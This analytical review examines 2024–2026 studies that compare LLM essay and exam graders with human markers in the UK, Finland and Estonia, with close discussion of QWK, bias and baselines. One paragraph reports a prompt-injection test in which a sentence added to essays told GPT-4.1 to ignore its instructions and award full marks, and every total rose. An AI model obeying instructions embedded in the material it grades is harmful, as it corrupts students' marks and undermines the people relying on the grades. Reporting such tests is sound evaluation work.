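A grader can have a high within-one rate but a low kappa. In a promotional newsletter, Teaching Lab Studio reported that another product, EnlightenAI, was within one point of human scores on 98% of 437 papers. It also reported a plain kappa of 0.33 and a QWK of 0.67. CoGrader's kappas may well be higher, given its exact-agreement rate, but nobody can calculate them from the 98.3% figure.

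### What a study needs to report

A reader can make sense of an accuracy claim if the study gives the following, ideally for each question type separately:

- The scale, including the lowest and highest marks, the size of the steps and any conversion into classes.
- The distribution of both the reference grades and the model's grades. A full table like the one for grader B is best, because readers can calculate nearly everything else from it.
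- The exact-agreement rate, and whether the reference contains half points that the model couldn't give.
- The within-one rate, with the tolerance stated in marks and a note on whether exact matches count towards it.
- The signed bias, preferably also as a share of the maximum mark, which is how Fox and colleagues give it for essays.
- A chance-corrected score such as QWK, with its weights and a note on whether the study pooled different questions.
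- The human–human baseline on the same answers, using the same measures. With three human graders, as in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), this means calculating kappa for each pair, since Cohen's formula only takes two raters.
- A confidence interval. With 100 answers, B's 56% exact agreement could plausibly be anything from 46% to 66%, and with 1,000 answers the range would be 53% to 59%. For a claim about matching humans, the interval should be around the difference between the model's agreement and the humans', as it is in Fox and colleagues' study.

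## Tests against official marks in school examinations

School exams are a good test for LLM graders because examiners mark them to a published standard, and often mark them twice. Three studies from 2026 compared models with examiners in the UK, Finland and Estonia. The Finnish study used marks that counted towards students' results. The other two used practice exams, but had two human markers for every answer.

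| | GCSE mock exams | Finnish matriculation exam | Estonian trial exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 32,534, to 328 questions | 1,016, to one question | 781 essays from grade 9, 764 from grade 12 |
| Subject | English, maths, biology, chemistry, physics | Geography | Estonian |
| Scale | Varies, up to 40 for creative writing | 0–15 | 0–27 |
| Reference grade | Each of two examiners in turn | Final official mark | Mean of two markers |
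| Human baseline | QWK between the examiners | None | Each marker's distance from the mean of both |
| Models | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Gemma models current in mid-2026 | GPT-4o | Three OpenAI and two Gemini models from 2024 and 2025 |

### GCSE mock exams in five subjects

Fox and colleagues tested the newest models and used by far the most answers. The answers came from mock exams set by Medly AI, where all three authors work. The two examiners marked independently and nobody resolved their differences, although the paper's abstract mentions an "examiner consensus". The main results are each model's average QWK with the two examiners. The paper uses the mean of the examiners' marks only to measure leniency on essays.

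Every model got the same short prompt and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so all except Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a mark without working through the answer first.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners (QWK) | Examiner with examiner (QWK) | Difference, with 95% interval | Perfect grader with one examiner (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.81 |
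| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.92 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) | 0.83 |

I calculated the last column as the square root of the examiners' QWK, which assumes that QWK behaves like a correlation here.

In all three rows, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, as one would expect if its errors were smaller than a person's. On English essays, GPT-5.5 closed about two thirds of the gap between an ordinary examiner and a perfect grader. In maths, the best model closed about a quarter of the gap, but the interval starts at zero, so it is safer to say that it marked about as consistently as a second examiner.

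Picking the best model in each subject slightly exaggerates the lead. The paper names at least eight models, and the top result on a given set of answers is probably partly luck, which the intervals don't account for. The finding that models match examiners doesn't depend on picking the best model, because most models reached the examiners' level in maths and science, and models of all sizes did in English. The differences between models were mostly within the margin of error, and larger models weren't reliably better. The gaps were widest in maths, where Google's Gemini models agreed with the examiners more closely than OpenAI's did.

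The English result is the most striking but the least certain, because it rests on 899 answers to eight questions, less than 3% of the data. Fox and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing whole questions at random 2,000 times and recomputing the difference each time. This is a sensible way to estimate how a model would do on new questions, but intervals based on only eight questions tend to be too narrow.

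The size of the lead also depends on how good the examiners were. Exam board examiners for real GCSEs have taught for 20 years on average, and the regulator Ofqual oversees the marking, according to the official guidance *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). The benchmark paper describes its examiners only as qualified. If they were less consistent than exam board examiners, they were easier to beat.

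On the essays, the models made errors of similar size, but some graded more harshly than others. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were closest to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 26B were the harshest.

In 15% of answers, students wrote or drew some part by hand on a screen. The share was 44% in maths, 13% in physics, 10% in chemistry, 4% in biology and zero in English. Maths had both the most handwriting and the highest agreement, so models can agree closely with official marks even when many answers include handwriting. How much handwriting lowers agreement is unknown, because Fox and colleagues give no separate result for handwritten answers. Comparing subjects doesn't settle it either, because maths mark schemes leave examiners less to decide. For example, a model with a QWK of 0.92 on typed maths questions and 0.78 on handwritten ones would average about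 0.86, the same as the best model's score. The program recorded the handwriting as pen strokes, which probably gives a cleaner image than a scanned exam paper.

Fox and colleagues conclude that today's LLMs work as a reliable second marker, at a list price of $1 to $120 per 1,000 papers. The evidence supports this for these mock exams. However, a model could not be the only marker of a real GCSE in England. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* restates that the regulator's rules prohibit using AI alone to decide a student's mark.

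### A geography question in Finland

The Finnish study has a better reference grade but a much narrower test. Finland's matriculation exam is the national exam at the end of upper secondary school, and 2,372 students took its geography section in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,016 wrote answers in Finnish to a question about the three types of rainfall. Each type was worth five points: one for naming it, up to three for explaining how it forms, and one for saying where it occurs. The answers averaged 170 words and scored an average of 9.2 out of 15 points.

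Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra compared marks given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the final official marks. The data didn't include the teachers' preliminary marks, which would have been a useful baseline for agreement between human graders.

The grading program chose the passages for each prompt by retrieval-augmented generation. It converted the student's answer and every passage of the course material and marking guidelines into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then added the five passages whose embeddings were closest to the answer's to the prompt, with the most relevant ones at the beginning and end because models tend to overlook material in the middle. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to reason step by step and to mark only by the guidelines and the textbook.

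Retrieval may not have been necessary for this task. The paper gives the total length of its texts as 1.27 million characters, but the 1,016 student answers, which averaged 1,247 characters, add up to almost exactly that. The textbook chapter was probably short, and the guidelines were only 250 words, so both might have fitted into every prompt. The researchers report no run without retrieval, so it is unclear how much it helped.

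The table below gives the results for a single run and for the most frequent mark from five runs. For comparison, the last column shows the results if every student got 11 points, which I calculated from the paper's distribution of official marks.

| Distance from the official mark | GPT-4o, one run | GPT-4o, five runs | Everyone gets 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20.2% | 22.7% | 9.2% |
| Within one point | not given | 52.9% | 30.4% |
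| Within two points | 71.6% | 75.0% | 48.7% |
| Five or more points off | 3.9% | 3.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-4o was far more accurate than giving every answer the same mark, especially at avoiding large errors. Its marks had a correlation of 0.87 with the official marks and differed from them by 1.63 points on average. It was also lenient, marking 53.9% of the answers too high and 23.3% too low. The four extra runs made only a small difference.

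The paper's main result is the 75% of marks within two points, all of which its main table labels "correct". Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra justify this by saying that expert markers typically vary by about as much. That may be true, but they have no second set of human marks to check whether it holds for these answers. Two points is the difference between the lowest and the highest credit for explaining how one type of rain forms.

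The question may have been well suited to machine grading. The official guidelines list 24 keywords, eight for each type of rainfall, and the number of different keywords in an answer correlated with the official mark at 0.83. A program that only counted keywords would have tracked the official marks nearly as closely as GPT-4o did. The results on this exam are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o judges an argument, although it may have done more than count keywords.

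The researchers also looked for answers where GPT-4o had misjudged how a student used the keywords. They found such errors in 3.4% of answers, although their conclusion gives 3.8%. In 1.8% of answers, the examiners gave a lower mark than GPT-4o did because they noticed that the student had misused the terms. In another 1.6%, they gave a higher mark because the student showed understanding with few of the expected terms. The paper describes the other 96.6% as free of such errors, which is probably too optimistic. According to the paper's summary of its method, the researchers checked only answers on which the model was at least five points off, so they would have missed a misread term that changed the mark by a point or two.

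### Grading the Finnish answers in English

GPT-4o was trained on far more English than Finnish text, so Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra tested whether it would grade better in English. They took the 254 answers that it had marked at least three points away from the official mark, had an LLM translate them, and graded them again with English versions of the guidelines and course material. The new mark was closer to the official one for 52.7% of these answers and further away for 15.0%. Among the answers that had been five or more points off, 76.7% received a closer mark. The paper reports that the share of marks within two points of the official one rose from 75% to 85%.

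The 85% comes from regrading only some of the answers in English. The other 762 kept their Finnish marks and all counted as successes, so the regrading could only raise the figure. It brought about 100 answers to within two points, but that gain would have disappeared if translation had pushed 13% of the other 762 out of that range. This is plausible, because 15% of the regraded answers got worse even though they started out badly wrong, and an answer that already has the right mark can't improve.

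Regrading only the answers with the least accurate marks also favours any second attempt. Some marks are far off because of an unlucky combination of the student's wording and the prompt, and almost any change, including a reworded Finnish prompt, would bring some of them closer to the official marks. A fair test would grade all 1,016 answers in both languages. A smaller check would be to grade the same 254 answers again in Finnish with a different prompt and count how many marks became more accurate.

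Translation can also change the answers. *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit* (2026) points out that translation systems are designed to produce fluent text and may smooth out fragments and misspellings, which can shift scores. One of the Finnish study's authors, who had written the textbook chapter in both languages, checked the translations and found no differences in content. Nobody else checked them or translated them back into Finnish for comparison.

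I think GPT-4o quite likely marked somewhat better in English, but this experiment can't show by how much. The result may also be out of date, since the paper describes several newer models as more advanced.

### Essays in Estonia's trial exams

The Estonian researchers mentioned earlier gave the models a harder task. Grade 9 students wrote about 200 words on teenagers' eating habits, and grade 12 students wrote about 400 words on a social question. The rubric has nine categories, each worth 0 to 3 points. Some cover the argument and the use of source texts, and five cover language and layout, such as vocabulary and punctuation. The models graded each essay nine times, once for each category, and gave a brief reason before each mark.

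| Grade and human average | Model | Average error (MAE, out of 27) | Signed bias | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 9 (16.08) | GPT-4o | 2.66 | +0.46 | 67% |
| | o4-mini | 2.68 | 0.00 | 68% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 2.94 | +1.71 | 64% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.95 | −1.11 | 61% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.24 | −3.66 | 46% |
| Grade 12 (13.92) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.35 | +1.73 | 55% |
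| | GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | 4.69 | +4.27 | 39% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 4.97 | +4.68 | 36% |

The grade 9 results are fairly good, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but the grade 12 results are not. GPT-4.1 gave essays an average of 18.6 points, compared with 13.9 from the human markers, and almost all of its error came from marking too high. The 4.68-point gap is a third of the average human mark, although the researchers call the biases relatively small. Telling the model to be stricter reduced the gap by less than half a point.

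The human range in the last column can be wider than the gap between the two markers' totals, which favours the models. The researchers got the bottom of the range by adding up the lower human mark in each category, and the top by adding up the higher one. Suppose two markers differ by one point in each of six categories, and each is the stricter one in three. Their totals are identical, but the range is six points wide. Even so, GPT-4.1 fell outside the range on nearly two thirds of the grade 12 essays, so the paper's conclusion that the models always stayed within it doesn't fit its own table.

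The comparison with human error is biased against the models. For each category, the researchers measured how far each of the two human markers was from their mean mark, and charted the models' errors against that distance. But the mean includes each marker's own mark, so an equally good third marker would be about 1.7 times as far from it. In some categories, such as vocabulary, the models' errors were still close to the human markers', so the models may have marked those as well as a person would. The researchers give no equivalent human figure for the total out of 27, so it isn't clear how an average error of 2.66 compares with a third marker's.

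#### Why the models were more lenient in grade 12

Two models marked both sets of essays, and both became nearly three points more lenient relative to the human markers. GPT-4.1's bias went from +1.71 to +4.68, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from −1.11 to +1.73.

This may be because the human markers expected more of the older students, while the models didn't raise their standards as far. The older students probably wrote better, yet the human average fell by 2.2 points from grade 9 to grade 12, while the two models' averages rose by 0.7 or 0.8. The grade 12 rubric, which the models had in their prompts, is stricter in places. For example, it allows only one punctuation mistake for full marks, where the grade 9 rubric allows two. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the topics and the markers may also have differed between the two exams.

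#### Other tests on the same essays

For the five categories on language and layout, the researchers also trained conventional statistical models on the human marks, using features such as missing commas and rare words. These models did as well as the LLMs or better, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and layout. Part of their advantage is artificial, because they could predict 1.5 when the markers had given 1 and 2, while the LLMs were limited to whole numbers. Even so, conventional models may be better suited than LLMs to tasks such as counting commas.

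The researchers also tried to trick GPT-4.1 by adding a sentence to each of 100 grade 9 essays that told the model to ignore its instructions and give full marks. The total rose for every essay, by 6.4 points on average and by 16 at most. The prompt had no protection against this kind of attack, and a human reader would notice the sentence at once. But agreement with examiners on honest essays doesn't measure how a grader handles essays that try to manipulate it.

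In another experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the grade 12 task, then graded them with the stricter prompt and gave 19 of them full marks. The two human markers had given full marks only nine times in total across the 764 student essays. No person graded the 20 essays, so the high marks could mean that the essays were good, that GPT-4.1 grades leniently, or that it gives higher marks to text like its own.

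#### Bias between groups of students

The bias figures in the table show how lenient or severe each model was towards students as a whole. The Estonian researchers did not test whether the models treated some groups, such as boys or students with another first language, differently from the way human markers did. A model with an average bias of zero, like o4-mini, could still be two points too generous to half the students and two points too harsh on the other half. The researchers recommend checking for group bias before using such a system in a real exam.

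In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, to study how a version of Google's Gemma 3 scored writers with different first languages. The same check was impossible with the Finnish data, which contained no information about the students.

#### The trial exams and the real ones

Each reference grade in the Estonian test was the mean of two human markers' grades. The real exam adds a third reading when the two markers disagree widely, but the test did not. Some of the models' largest errors may therefore come from essays on which one marker's grade was far off.

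Estonia is also moving to computer-based exams more slowly than some expected. Daily Baltic's *Ministry defends e-exams as teachers question schools’ readiness* (2026) reports that students leaving lower secondary school will take English and Estonian as a second language on computers in spring 2027. The main Estonian exam will not move to computers yet because officials want to make the digital version easier to use. The ministry says one benefit of the change is less marking, but the head of the language teachers' association said this hadn't persuaded teachers.

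### How far the results carry over

Disagreements between a model and a reference grade are easier to interpret when the grade was made carefully. If GPT-4o differed from a Finnish official mark by five points, the model was probably wrong, because a teacher and then a supervised team of examiners had assessed the answer. A five-mark difference between a model and a single GCSE examiner could just as well have been the examiner's error. However, only the GCSE study measured how much competent people disagree about the same answers.

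GPT-4o was tested in both the Finnish and the Estonian study, and its average error was about 11% of the scale in Finland and 10% in grade 9 in Estonia. The similarity is probably a coincidence, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-4o is about 10% off in small languages generally. The Estonian total adds up nine separate marks, so some of the errors cancel out, but the Estonian reference is also noisier, which makes the model look worse.

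The studies also can't show how much the language of an exam matters, because they differ in nearly everything else too. Even if translating answers helped GPT-4o grade Finnish geography, it wouldn't help with much of the Estonian rubric, because translating an essay removes the student's spelling and punctuation.

Results don't carry over easily between subjects in the same language either. In the GCSE study, the best model's QWK was 0.86 in maths and 0.74 in the sciences, and the examiners' own agreement varied even more. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* reports strong variation between tasks within a single subject. Such variation can come partly from the reference grades. In the physics study, 22 question setters marked the answers to their own exam questions, while three other people, who had a model answer but no mark scheme, marked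 a separate set of answers by majority vote.

The Estonian results show most clearly the risk of applying a correction from one exam to another, because the language, the models and most of the rubric were the same in both exams. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1.11 points too strict on the grade 9 essays and 1.73 points too generous on the grade 12 essays. If a school had added 1.11 points to every mark based on the grade 9 result, the grade 12 marks would have been 2.84 points too generous.

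## Tests against degree classes on university essays

OPRAISE, the psychology study led from Cambridge, measured how often LLM graders and human markers gave an essay the same British degree class. The five classes run from First down to Fail. An upper second, the class just below a First, means a mark in the 60s.

For the study, 125 students volunteered 761 pieces of work they had submitted between 2022 and 2025 at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them in March 2026. For each model, the researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the one that produced the smallest errors. All three chosen prompts included the approximate share of essays in each class at the essay's university. The researchers also combined the three models' marks into an ensemble, a mean weighted towards the models that had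 been more accurate at that university.

The reference grade is the student's ordinary mark after moderation. *How is my work marked?*, a student handbook page from the University of York, describes a common form of moderation in which the first marker's grades stand if a second marker approves the standard of the marking. A moderated mark may therefore be one person's judgement. Nobody marked the OPRAISE essays again for the study, so it has no human–human baseline of its own.

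### Results by university

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Average human mark (standard deviation) | 68.0 (8.6) | 62.6 (6.8) | 62.5 (11.2) |
| Ensemble gives the same class | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Same class if every essay got an upper second | 53% | about 50% | 36% |
| Ensemble's average error (MAE, in marks) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Ensemble's QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

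The ensemble's figures come from OPRAISE's May 2026 report. The project's fuller October paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gives nearly the same figures for the 608 essays not used to choose the prompts. The figures for giving every essay an upper second follow from the shares of essays in that class. For Nottingham, those shares come only from the essays used to choose the prompts.

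On class agreement, the ensemble did no better at Manchester Met than if it had given every essay an upper second. It beat that baseline slightly at Nottingham and by ten percentage points at Cambridge. Even the Cambridge lead is uncertain. With 106 test essays, the 63% agreement there could plausibly be between 54% and 72%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each student contributed about six essays on average.

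The ensemble's root mean squared error on the test essays was 7.3 at Cambridge, 6.7 at Nottingham and 10.5 at Manchester Met. This measure is the square root of the average squared gap, so it weights large errors more heavily than MAE does. Giving every essay its university's average mark would have produced errors of 9.0, 7.0 and 11.2 respectively, which are the standard deviations of the human marks.

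The models' grades reflected essay quality to some extent at all three universities, since their QWKs were well above 0. But at Nottingham and Manchester Met, the grades were not much more accurate than giving every essay the average mark.

Each model's own results on the test essays were:

| University | Model | Same class | MAE | Signed bias | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 6.3 | −4.2 | 0.49 |
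| | Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 5.1 | −1.1 | 0.48 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 58% | 5.0 | −2.6 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 5.9 | −3.7 | 0.41 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 5.1 | −0.8 | 0.38 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48% | 5.7 | −2.9 | 0.35 |
| Manchester Met | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 8.3 | −3.4 | 0.33 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 8.6 | −1.8 | 0.32 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 35% | 8.5 | −2.8 | 0.28 |

All three models marked too strictly at all three universities. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two, so a department that chose its grader from the Cambridge results could easily have chosen badly. Some of the strictness is easy to remove. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks, a correction the researchers had worked out on the other essays, reduced its average error across the three universities from 7.4 marks to 6.7.

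Randomness in the models explains little of the disagreement. OPRAISE had each model mark a sample of 100 essays again over five days. Gemini's marks were identical for 99% of essays, Claude's for 98% and GPT-5.4's for 84%. On a larger sample of 165, GPT-5.4 gave 87% of essays the same class in all five runs, and the other two did so for at least 98%.

### Why the results don't rank the universities

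The samples from the three departments differed in too many ways to show whether Cambridge marks more reliably than Manchester Met, or whether its essays are easier to mark. The Cambridge essays all came from exams and averaged about 1,300 words. The Manchester Met pieces were all coursework, averaged about 1,700 words, and included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces as well as essays. Nottingham's were a mixture of coursework and exam answers. The students and markers also differed between departments. The students were volunteers, so the marks may not be typical of any of the three departments.

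The University of Cambridge's May 2026 news article *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* attributed the differences in accuracy to the range of grades, which it said was narrowest at Cambridge. The October figures don't support this, because Nottingham had the narrowest range and a QWK well below Cambridge's.

The October paper also tested the explanation directly. The ensemble's average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, and the researchers calculated that only 0.4 marks of this gap would disappear if both universities had the same mixture of classes. The rest arose because the ensemble was less accurate at Manchester Met on essays of the same class. For essays that humans had marked in the 60s, its average error was 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. All three universities allow only the marks 62, 65 and 68 in that range, so giving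 each of these essays a 65 would have been wrong by at most three marks.

The remaining 2.7 marks must be due to something about the assignments, the writing or the human marks. Assignment type doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the ensemble's average error at Manchester Met was between 7.7 and 9.1 marks for every common type. However, the ensemble marked research reports there 6.0 marks below the human mark, compared with 1.4 below for essays. Noisier human marks could also be a cause, but confirming this would require a second set of human marks.

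### How far the models compressed the marks

OPRAISE measures score compression by dividing the standard deviation of a model's marks by that of the human marks, with 1.0 as the ideal. The ratio ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. OPRAISE warns that compression makes the models least accurate on the best and worst essays.

An ideal of 1.0 is too high when the reference is a single mark, because a perfect grader's marks would not contain the human markers' errors and so would vary less. If two markers correlate at 0.6, a perfect grader would score √0.6, or 0.77. By that standard, Claude's marks at Nottingham were spread out about as much as they should have been. Gemini's marks at Cambridge were certainly too bunched, because a perfect grader would score as low as 0.47 only if two markers correlated at about 0.22.

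### Length, vocabulary and complex sentences

OPRAISE's report describes the models as "oversensitive to linguistic features", meaning they gave higher marks to longer essays with more varied words and more complex sentences. The Cambridge news article put "style over substance" in its headline. The more detailed analysis in the October paper supports a weaker claim.

The researchers measured 33 features of each essay, such as word count, average sentence length and the share of rare words. Many of these overlap, so the researchers condensed them into six broader components and calculated how well those predicted the marks. For each of the three components that mattered for the ensemble, the table shows how many extra marks went with an essay that was one standard deviation above average on that component and average on the others.

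| Component | Ensemble | Human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| Richness of vocabulary | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Sentence complexity | +0.9 | 0.0 |

Human markers rewarded length at least as much as the models did, and rewarded vocabulary nearly as much. Only sentence complexity raised the models' marks without raising the human ones, and it added less than a mark. That effect is small compared with average errors of five to eight marks, but a consistent bias could still be unfair to students who write plainly or in a second language.

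In the paper, the six components, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the ensemble's marks, 32% to 37% in single models' marks, and 11.1% in the human marks. Because the models' marks were closer together than the human marks, a mark or two for vocabulary made up more of the difference between essays.

Two other things inflate the contrast. Human marks contain random error, which no feature of an essay can predict. The models' prompts also named the university and gave its usual spread of marks, so it isn't surprising that the university helps to predict the models' marks. The contrast was absent at Nottingham, where the ensemble's marks followed only 14 of the 33 features more closely than the human marks did, compared with 27 at Cambridge and 29 at Manchester Met.

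### Seven criteria for each bioscience essay

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) compared marks on each criterion of the rubric as well as overall marks, whereas OPRAISE compared only overall marks. The researchers, most of them at Cardiff University, took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, each with a log of how the student had researched it. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, including content, organisation, presentation and the justification of choices, and the overall mark was a weighted mean of the seven.

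Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, then marked the same criteria in four conditions:

- A: the model got the rubric and the essay.
- B: it got the same material, but marked the essays one after another in a single chat.
- C: it also got human marks to learn from.
- D: it got human marks together with the markers' written feedback.

Each of the two models marked the essays under four conditions, producing eight sets of marks to compare with the human ones. The table gives the lowest and highest gaps, and positive numbers mean ChatGPT gave higher marks than the humans.

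| | Overall mark | Marks on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap over the 50 essays | −3.6 to +7.3 | −8.0 to +16.1 |
| Gap on one essay | −24 to +21 | −37 to +40 |

GPT-4o in condition A came closest to the human average overall mark of 66.1, averaging 1.2 marks higher, but its marks for presentation were 8.0 too low. GPT-5.1 Instant in condition A was too strict overall. All the other sets of marks were too generous, by more than seven marks in condition B, and they remained too generous in conditions C and D despite the human marks in those conditions.

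An overall mark can look accurate because errors on different criteria cancel out. Suppose seven criteria count equally and a human gives 62 on each. A model that gives 72 on two, 52 on another two and 62 on the rest also gives 62 overall. The student gets the right mark, but feedback based on the criteria would be too positive on two and too negative on another two.

The same effect appeared when the researchers had the models mark 15 essays five times. Marks on single criteria typically varied by three to five marks, while the overall mark varied by about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Averages over many essays hide errors in a similar way. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported a gap of 40 between an AI's grade and a human's for one essay, but that gap was in the mark for organisation alone. The largest gap in an overall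 mark was 24.

The most damaging result for ChatGPT is that its marks barely rose with the human ones. Under Kay and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. A ten-mark difference between two essays therefore shrank to less than half a mark, compared with 2.5 to 3 marks in OPRAISE. Kay and colleagues write that the models may "broadly recognise" better and weaker essays, which seems generous.

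Some features of the study make ChatGPT look worse than it would on an ordinary set of essays. The researchers chose essays to cover the range of marks, and markers are more likely to have misjudged essays with very high or low marks. Several academics marked the essays, so differences in how strictly they marked count as ChatGPT's errors. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that treating the human mark as reliable is "possibly flawed" and recommend using a consensus grade in future work. The models were also getting old, as ChatGPT had reached version 5.5 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. These problems probably explain part of the poor agreement, but they hardly explain why ChatGPT's marks differed by one where the human's differed by 30.

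### Whether "not ready" is the right conclusion

OPRAISE found no model "good enough" to mark essays, although it also reports that agreement at Cambridge was close to that expected between two human markers. Kay and colleagues write that universities should not rely on LLMs to grade extended work. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* (2026) generalises from two versions of ChatGPT to generative AI as a whole.

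Whether the ensemble grades as well as a second human marker depends on how closely human markers agree with each other. The October paper cites earlier research on British psychology degrees that found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers across compulsory courses. The ensemble's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Met. If Cambridge markers correlate with each other at 0.47, even a perfect grader would correlate with one of them at only 0.69, and the ensemble could hardly have done better. If they correlate at 0.93, a perfect grader would reach 0.96, and the ensemble did much worse than a second marker would. The essays that OPRAISE collected are consistent with either figure.

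The same evidence is missing for OPRAISE's statement that class agreement fell short of what universities would normally require. The report gives neither the required level nor a figure for agreement between two human markers, which can also be low. *What is the role of double-marking?*, by Smith, Sinclair and colleagues, found that two markers put only 39.8% of 171 medical essays in the same band in one year and 36.8% of 68 in another, with a weighted kappa of 0.12. These percentages are far below the ensemble's agreement at Cambridge and about level with its class agreement at Manchester Met. But the essays came from a single course at the University of Aberdeen around 1999, and the markers included both academic doctors and practising doctors who taught students, two groups whose marks correlated poorly, so it would be unwise to treat these results as normal for human markers.

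For Manchester Met, "not ready" is a well-supported practical judgement, whatever the quality of the human marks. A department can't use a grader to assign classes if it matches the official class no more often than giving every essay an upper second would. The Cardiff results justify the same verdict on those two versions of ChatGPT. At Cambridge the question is still open, and the researchers could largely settle it by having a second academic mark the 133 essays without seeing the first mark.

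## Comparisons of model families on the same answers

A fair comparison of model families, such as Claude and Gemini, needs models from each to grade the same answers under the same instructions, because separate studies also differ in their answers, markers and prompts. Researchers have published several such comparisons since 2024, and no family is the most accurate in all of them. Models usually differ much more in strictness than in how well they rank students, but a family that is strict in one study is sometimes lenient in another.

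### Four models and no human grade

An early Finnish comparison, *Evaluating Students' Open-ended Written Responses with LLMs* (Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra, 2024), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large on 54 answers from a master's course in geography. The answers were in English, averaged 152 words and dealt with three academic articles. Each model graded every answer twenty times, ten at temperature 0 and ten at 0.5, on the Finnish university scale from 0 (fail) to 5 (excellent). The table shows how often each model gave each grade at temperature 0.

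| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 10% | 48% | 18% | 21% | 0% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 35% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 20% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 12% | 49% | 21% | 5% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 22% | 34% | 16% | 10% | 14% | 2.5 |

GPT-3.5 failed about one in seven answers and gave one in five the top grade, a 5. Claude 3 failed one in sixty and never gave a 5. But the four models' average grades differed by no more than 0.3, so a teacher who compared only class averages would have seen little difference between the models.

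The study had no human grades, so these results don't show which model was right. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra argued that a single human marker can be wrong too, and treated the most frequent of the models' 40 grades for each answer as the correct one. By that standard, Claude 3 was "accurate" 63% of the time at temperature 0, GPT-4 58%, Mistral Large 57% and GPT-3.5 25%. These figures measure only how often each model gave the most common grade, so GPT-3.5 would have come last even if it had been the only one to grade as the professor would have.

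The vote also favoured models that graded consistently. Mistral Large gave 83% of the answers the same grade all ten times, so that grade got ten votes, while GPT-3.5 did so for only 19% and usually split its votes. The order of the models also changed with the temperature. At 0.5, GPT-4 came first with 59% and Claude 3 fell to 49%. The worry about relying on one marker is fair, but adding markers would address it better than removing the only one.

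### Comparisons with human grades

Later studies do have human grades, but only one of those below has a consensus grade. *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* (2026) compares four models with human raters' consensus scores on 232 short answers from a university course. The other studies use ordinary course or exam marks:

- Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, used 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions at a Spanish university. An instructor had graded them from 0 to 10. The models saw the question, the answer and the instructor's ideal answer.
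- *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) covers 92 class diagrams, which show the parts of a planned program and the links between them. Three teaching assistants shared out the marking and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each of 40 criteria. All six models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and they worked from a description of each diagram in words.
- Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, used 28 students' answers to seven exam questions in discrete mathematics, on topics such as proofs, probability and shortest paths.
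- Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used 1,752 handwritten papers from four mathematics exams for entry to engineering degrees in Belgium. A team of four to seven people per subject had given the official marks.
- Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, used 56 undergraduate projects and teaching assistants' marks on 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

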